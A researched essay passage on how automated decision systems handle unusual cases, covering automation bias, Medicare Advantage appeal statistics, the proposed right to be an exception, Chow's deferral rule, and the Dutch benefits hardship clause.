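Even a reviewer with full information and authority may follow the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 complete mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

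At a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software gave each report a risk score, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other evidence. The study was observational and covered only one office, but it gives some reason to think reviewers can catch errors when they have information the software lacked.

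People may also defer to other people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that Dutch participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. A reviewer who sees a colleague's refusal before reviewing a case may therefore be swayed by it as much as by an algorithm's.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) concludes that none of accuracy, a person's interest in taking part, the need for individual reasons, or wider social effects justifies a general right to a human decision. Human judgement can be worse than a machine's. Flint, Michigan, abandoned a machine-learning model that was good at locating dangerous water pipes, and people choosing without it found far fewer. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision"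 that also respects privacy, equality and due process, and he would not let machines make moral judgements.

Calibration does little, though, for people whose cases the designers didn't anticipate. A credit score is well calibrated if, among all the people it gives a 10% risk of default, about 10% default. The thin-file estimate in the credit example was right on average and still led the lender to refuse a reliable woman. Huq's own article shows what a person can add. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was denied housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came out only because one conscientious official looked into it.

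### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Good figures on appeals exist for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments. If an insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can ask it to reconsider and can send more medical evidence. If the insurer still refuses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

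KFF, a health-policy research organisation, counted 3.2 million full or partial denials in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the denials they reconsidered. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

It is tempting to conclude that about 82% of all denials were wrong. A 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth reasoned in this way about nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleged a 90% error rate, based on the share of denials reversed on appeal. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Taken together, those numbers would show errors in just 0.18% of denials and reveal nothing about the rest. (UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.)

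The same problem arises with KFF's figures. Let e be the share of denials that were wrong among those nobody appealed, and count every reversal as an error:

share of all denials that were wrong = 0.117 × 0.817 + 0.883 × e ≈ 0.096 + 0.883e

The overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unchallenged denial was correct (e = 0), to about 98%, if every one was wrong (e = 1). The success rate on appeal cannot narrow this range. As with Australia's aged-care reviews, people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make e lower than 82%. But patients who are too ill to appeal, or who don't realise anything is wrong, may have equally strong cases.

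To estimate e, someone has to check denials regardless of whether anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this in a 2022 report, using a random sample of 250 advance-approval denials from one week in June 2019. Experts found that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. If that rate also held in 2023:

e ≈ (0.13 − 0.096) ÷ 0.883 ≈ 0.04

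On these numbers, about 4% of unappealed denials were wrong, compared with 82% of appealed ones. That would still be more than 100,000 wrong denials in a year. The estimate is rough because the two sources cover different years, and an insurer may reverse a reasonable denial after seeing new evidence.

People with unusual circumstances could easily be among those who never appeal. The grandmother's letter gave her no reason to suspect a mistake, and PPC Land reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention. A random sample can include people like her, but a sample of 250, as in the Home Office's asylum pilots, would probably contain too few of them to show how often they are wrongly refused.

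## Proposals for catching exceptions before a decision takes effect

Some proposals would make decision-makers look for people with unusual circumstances before refusing them. Appeals come after the refusal, and reviews of sampled denials come later still. By then the person has already gone without the money or the flat.

### The right to be an exception

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a legal right for people assessed by machine-learning systems. Organisations usually defend such a system by citing its accuracy. The paper rejects the presumption behind that defence, that a rule that works well in general must suit every applicant. Accuracy is an average, so a model that is right 95% of the time may be wrong about one kind of applicant every time. Under the proposal, decision-makers would have to take proper care to rule out that a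 person is an exception before harming them on a model's advice.

Like Vredenburgh, they also worry about uniformity. If employers all buy the same hiring software, it may reject the same person for every job.

How much care is enough depends on three things, one of which is *individualisation*, or how much relevant information about the person the model uses. A loan model that considers age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that considers only age and address.

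More information would reduce some of a model's uncertainty, but some would remain because the outcome isn't settled yet. When a college admits a student, for example, it can't know whether she will find a good tutor or take a part-time job. Extra detail can even make a prediction less certain. If a medical model compares a patient with past patients of the same age, height and weight, adding her measurements for every year of her life will leave very few past patients who match.

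The third factor, *harm*, determines how much individualisation and certainty the decision-maker needs. Cen and Raghavan give the extreme example of deciding at birth whether to confine a baby for life because it might one day commit murder. Even if a model used every fact available that day, its prediction would be far too uncertain to justify confinement.

Before relying on a model, a decision-maker would have to assess the possible harm, show that the model uses enough information about the person, and show that the decision allows for the remaining uncertainty. If an official makes the final decision, the model's output must convey that uncertainty to her in a meaningful way.

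Amsterdam's model had no information about why the hypothetical woman who had lived in two refuges kept moving, and the old files probably include few women like her. The city would struggle to show that the score fit her case, so it would have to phone her before taking any harsher step.

US courts already require something similar for the most severe punishments. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must first consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the crime. Eric Loomis got less protection in Wisconsin, where a judge consulted a risk score from a secret formula before sentencing him to six years in prison. The state's highest court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because Loomis could have denied or explained the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan object that this left him to disprove a formula he couldn't examine,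 and the right they propose would put the burden on the state instead.

### How an exception differs from an error

Nobody can prove that a prediction was wrong without seeing the outcome. A man who is refused bail, for example, cannot prove that he would have come to court. Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, he could still argue that the judge had no good reason to think the prediction suited him.

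A correct decision can also violate the right. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, some of the sentences would be correct, but a coin toss is not a suitable way to sentence anyone. A careful decision-maker who turns out to be wrong has not violated the right, and an applicant can't cancel a decision just by calling herself an exception.

Cen and Raghavan borrow a procedure for challenges from US employment discrimination law. The applicant first shows that the organisation failed to properly consider harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The organisation can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The applicant can still win by proposing an alternative that avoids both problems.

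The organisation's reply could defeat the right where people most need it, because checking every file for a rare circumstance costs a lot per person helped. The paper also leaves open how to measure harm and how much certainty is enough. It covers only rules learned from data, so it would not help the grandmother whose claim failed because a form written by people offered only two options.

### When a model should pass a case to a person

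An older idea puts numbers on this trade-off. *Chow's rule*, which the computer scientist C. K. Chow set out in 1970 in work on pattern recognition, tells a system when to defer. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, passing a case to an official costs d, and the model has a probability p of being right. Deciding the case then has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should:

refer the case if 1 − p > d

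With d = 0.2, a model that is 70% confident has a 30% chance of error and should refer the case. At 95% confidence, the chance of error is 5%, so the model should decide the case itself.

The burden grows with the harm, as Cen and Raghavan want, because d is the cost of a referral *relative* to the cost of an error. If an official's time costs £40 per case:

| Harm from a wrong refusal | d | Confidence needed to refuse without a referral |
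|---|---|---|
| £200 | 0.20 | 80% |
| £800 | 0.05 | 95% |
| £4,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

The agency pays the £40 and the claimant suffers the harm, so an agency that looks only at its own budget will refer too few cases.

This simple version assumes the official is always right. If she gets 15% of referred cases wrong, the expected loss from a referral is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the model should now decide the case in which it is 70% confident.

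The rule depends on the model's own confidence, which is a more serious problem for unusual people. Suppose a model is 95% confident about each of 1,000 applicants and is right about 950 of them, so its confidence is accurate for the group as a whole. But ten of the applicants have come from refuges, and the model is wrong about all ten. With d = 0.2, it refers none of them. To have them referred, the agency would have to set d below 0.05, and the model would then refer all 1,000 applicants.

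The model's confidence is high for these ten because the data it has on them resembles everyone else's. Cen and Raghavan point out that exceptions are not always rare in the training data. They describe a computer science department that judges applicants for graduate study only by their degree subject and grades. Applicants with a degree in another subject can look the same on these measures whether they have years of relevant work experience or none.

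### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A separate check can compare each case with the training data, however confident the model is. In a simple version, suppose the claimants in an agency's files are on average 30 years older than the child, with a standard deviation of 6 years. The grandmother is 55 years older than her grandson:

(55 − 30) ÷ 6 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations

That is extremely unusual for a parent, so the check would send her claim to an official even if the fraud model's confidence were 99%. This improves on Chow's rule, which would have accepted the model's result.

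But the check can use only what the agency has recorded. It would not have flagged Mary Louis, the Massachusetts tenant, for her housing voucher, because SafeRent's score ignored vouchers. It could also miss the woman from the refuges, because her four addresses and savings are familiar from the old files and only the reason for them is unusual.

The check would also flag many people whose oddities don't matter. Suppose it flags anyone with a value in the rarest 1% for any field, and the fields are independent. With 15 fields, as in Amsterdam's model, it would flag:

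1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14% of applicants

A check that flags anyone with a one-in-a-hundred value in any field would flag 63% of people if it covered 100 independent fields. Almost everyone is unusual in some way, and the check doesn't identify which differences should change the decision. That judgment requires someone who knows the rule's purpose and has the power to depart from it. Dutch benefits staff did not think they had that power.

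### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch government pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. For years, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share risked losing the entire benefit. In an invented case, a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, and the benefit covers €10,000. The parents can prove payments of only €11,000:

all-or-nothing: repay €10,000

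in proportion: entitlement = 10,000 × 11 ÷ 12 ≈ €9,167, so repay €833

A shortfall of €1,000 therefore leaves them with a debt ten times as large.

From 2013 the benefits agency also used a machine-learning model to select applications for manual checks. For part of that time, one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. The model referred cases to people, in line with Chow's rule. But an official who found a small shortfall then applied the all-or-nothing rule, so a referral could ruin a family.

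Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), which the government sent to the lower house of parliament to explain its reform, accepts that the rules, the courts' reading of them and institutional bias at the agency all contributed to the serious and sometimes permanent financial trouble of large numbers of households.

A *hardship clause* lets officials depart from a rule when it has an unintended harsh result. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on new laws, recommended one for these benefits in 2004, according to the tax news site Nextens. The government refused because the tax service had to work like a "machine" and exceptions would take too much work. The law did contain a hardship clause, but it applied only to a few provisions, and ministers could use it only for whole groups of cases.

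On 23 October 2019 the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes ended the all-or-nothing approach, relying on a general duty to weigh people's interests that was already in administrative law. So the power to soften a result had arguably existed all along, but the agency and earlier courts had read the benefits law as ruling it out.

### What the new hardship clause allows

The 2020 reform widened the clause to individual cases and to every provision of the benefits laws. The clause applies when a rule has a seriously unfair result that lawmakers would have prevented if they had foreseen it. This test closely resembles Aristotle's account of equity.

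It also has firm limits. Officials may not use it to set aside a condition that lawmakers chose deliberately, so they must distinguish omissions from intended exclusions, which is often hard. The benefits agency cannot grant a new kind of exception itself and must forward the request to the finance ministry. If the ministry agrees, it writes a policy rule that also covers people in similar situations. If it refuses, the claimant cannot appeal the refusal but can still challenge the underlying decision about her benefit.

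Sending requests for exceptions to a ministry keeps decisions consistent, but officials who know a family can't act on what they know. Australia's planned process for exceptional aged-care cases could have the same weakness.

### How officials have used their powers

Staatscourant's *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (2024), the government's published policy on benefits, includes an exception made under the clause. Under Dutch rules, two adults at the same address generally count as "benefit partners" if a child of either one lives there too. A 30-year-old woman who moves in with her frail father, along with her young daughter, therefore becomes his benefit partner, and either of them may lose money. The ministry decided this was seriously unfair, and the agency can now ignore the partnership if she asks and shows that her father could not live independently without her care.

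Another exception covers people who received welfare as a loan that the council later turned into a gift. The gift counted as income in the year of the change, although the recipients had no extra money to spend. A third exception lets orphans under 23 who stay in the family home claim rent benefit.

The carer's exception is narrow, and would not apply if the same woman moved in with her father because she couldn't find a flat. *Evaluatie toeslagenstelsel* (Kok, Heil and colleagues, 2022), an evaluation for the finance ministry, had recommended abolishing the automatic partnership rule for these households altogether, since single parents who live with relatives often get much less than other single parents.

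The agency also has a separate power to reduce a particular debt, for example if a childcare company committed fraud without the parent's knowledge, or if the only fault is a missing signature that the parent can no longer obtain. A wrong estimate of income or an inability to pay is not normally enough, though the agency offers a payment plan to people who cannot pay. The claimant generally has to raise and prove the special circumstances.

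Kok and colleagues found that officials had rarely used this power up to the end of 2021, and that it had not yet contributed to the fall in repayment demands. About 130,000 households a year had trouble repaying, and many recipients still felt that the agency took no account of their personal situation. The government's 2024 policy sets out in detail when to make exceptions, but it does not show how many people receive them.

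More people may need an exception than use it. For example, people who separate may have to repay benefits because a former partner's income rose after they split up. The government scrapped a rule to prevent this in 2012 because it had fewer than 100 users a year. It brought the rule back in 2018, and almost 2,000 people used it in 2021, although it was still little known.

### Exceptions that landlords write in advance

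Dutch policy turns one person's hardship into a rule for a category of people. Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon found in *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) that large US landlords do something similar with tenant-screening software. The researchers interviewed 88 people involved in letting decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Landlords of every size accepted some applicants with bad records, because waiting for perfect tenants would leave flats empty.

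The landlords also had similar reasons for overlooking problems in applicants' records. According to Ari Waldman's review of the study for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend legal scholarship, they forgave applicants whom they saw as blameless, as reformed, or as having a problem unrelated to renting. They differed in how they found out whether those reasons applied. Small landlords who judged each case often phoned the applicant to ask what had happened, and sometimes forgave even serious criminal records if the explanation persuaded them.

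Large landlords had to decide in advance, with the screening company, which problems the software would ignore. They imagined typical people, such as a student with heavy education loans. They often made an exception for medical debt because people understand that a family can run it up through no fault of its own. They did not do the same for evictions, because the software could not distinguish unfairly evicted tenants from the worst ones. They also could not make an exception for a circumstance the data had no category for.

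This partly contradicts the idea that software removes discretion, because people still exercise it, but earlier, without an actual applicant in front of them. The exceptions then go to people whose stories executives already know. Kiviat asks who is left out because their circumstances are too rare or too hard for "a room of executives to anticipate".

Fortune reports that Louis could show she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. A small landlord might well have rented to her on that record. The screening software could have taken it into account only if somebody had thought beforehand to provide a field for it.

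### Whether exceptions cost too much

In 2025 Dienst Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, processed 250,000 calculations by hand because its automated system couldn't complete them. If each took half an hour, that was 125,000 hours, or about 80 full-time jobs. The agency expects to pay 8.3 million benefits in 2026. If it referred a tenth of them to staff for half an hour each, it would need about 280 people. That would be expensive but feasible for an agency that pays out €22 billion a year.

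Refusing to make exceptions also costs money. In 2020 the Dutch government expected the wider hardship policy to add €5 million a year to benefit spending, and expected to spend €500 million on putting right the childcare scandal and related problems. The comparison makes hardship clauses look better than they are, because a clause alone would not have stopped biased officials from choosing whom to pursue.

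A cheaper method is to let people object before a change takes effect. Ministerie van Financiën's *Stand van zaken Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) describes how the agency now uses data from childcare providers to correct some childcare benefits during the year, so that parents don't build up debts. Unlike HMRC in 2025, it writes to the parents first and gives them three weeks to stop the change. In a 2024 pilot, the agency could isolate the effect of the change for just over 100 people, and their corrected figures matched the final ones. The ministry expects to send 5,500 to 9,000 letters in 2026.

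### Judging people one at a time

Discretion can also treat similar people differently. Dutch MPs asked whether parents under different compensation schemes for the scandal would be treated unequally. Any scheme has to set a threshold, and people just below it may think it unfair. An advisory committee had suggested reopening old decisions only if at least €10,000 a year was at stake, but the government chose €1,500 because a smaller sum can hurt a poor family just as badly.

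Some philosophers of law would accept a degree of inconsistency. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) discusses *individual justice*, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them, and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it. If this is right, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, because any prediction from past cases is a generalisation.

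Cen and Raghavan accept part of this. They note that using a model to predict a student's results means holding her responsible for how earlier students performed. But they would still let a college reject her if the prediction were certain enough given the harm involved, whereas someone committed to individual justice would want a person to consider her application anyway.

Individual justice is hard to apply to millions of benefit claims because people also want equal treatment, which nobody can check without comparing cases. Officials generalise too, as Lipsky's legal-aid lawyers did with their standard forms. A sensible compromise is to let an official judge an unusual case on its merits and record the reason, so that others can apply it to the next similar person. The Dutch clause works well for recording and reusing reasons, but whoever makes the first decision is far removed from the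 claimant.

### Gaming, and who gets to ask

If officials are more lenient than software, people will try to reach an official. An applicant who learns that a blank answer triggers a referral may leave the box blank, and officials may coach their favourites, as they did in Boston. Agencies can reduce false claims by asking for proof, but that also shuts out honest people who have none.

Fear of abuse can lead to enforcement that does more harm than the abuse itself. Kok and colleagues explain that Dutch benefits began in 2006 with few checks, and some people exploited this. From 2012 politicians demanded tougher enforcement, which the government later judged too strict. Many of the mistakes that officials had treated as fraud turned out to be due to ignorance or difficulty keeping details up to date.

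There is better evidence for the objection that exceptions go to the people best able to ask for them. Kok and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 Dutch benefit recipients and found that people who were good at planning and keeping track of things, or who had friends or family to help, tended to have better experiences with benefits. The survey did not measure who obtained exceptions, but the same skills and support will help a claimant who must discover the carer's exception, request it and document her father's needs. People under financial stress sometimes leave their post unopened for fear of demands, so a letter that gives them three weeks to object may not protect them.

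An agency could look for eligible people itself. Dienst Toeslagen already uses its app to alert people who receive rent benefit but not healthcare benefit, which they may also be entitled to. It contacts about 2,500 people a week, and about 400 of them then log in to the benefits website. It could also alert adults who live with a parent known to need care. This would again rely on data matching, but a family matched by mistake would receive an unnecessary message rather than lose a month's income.
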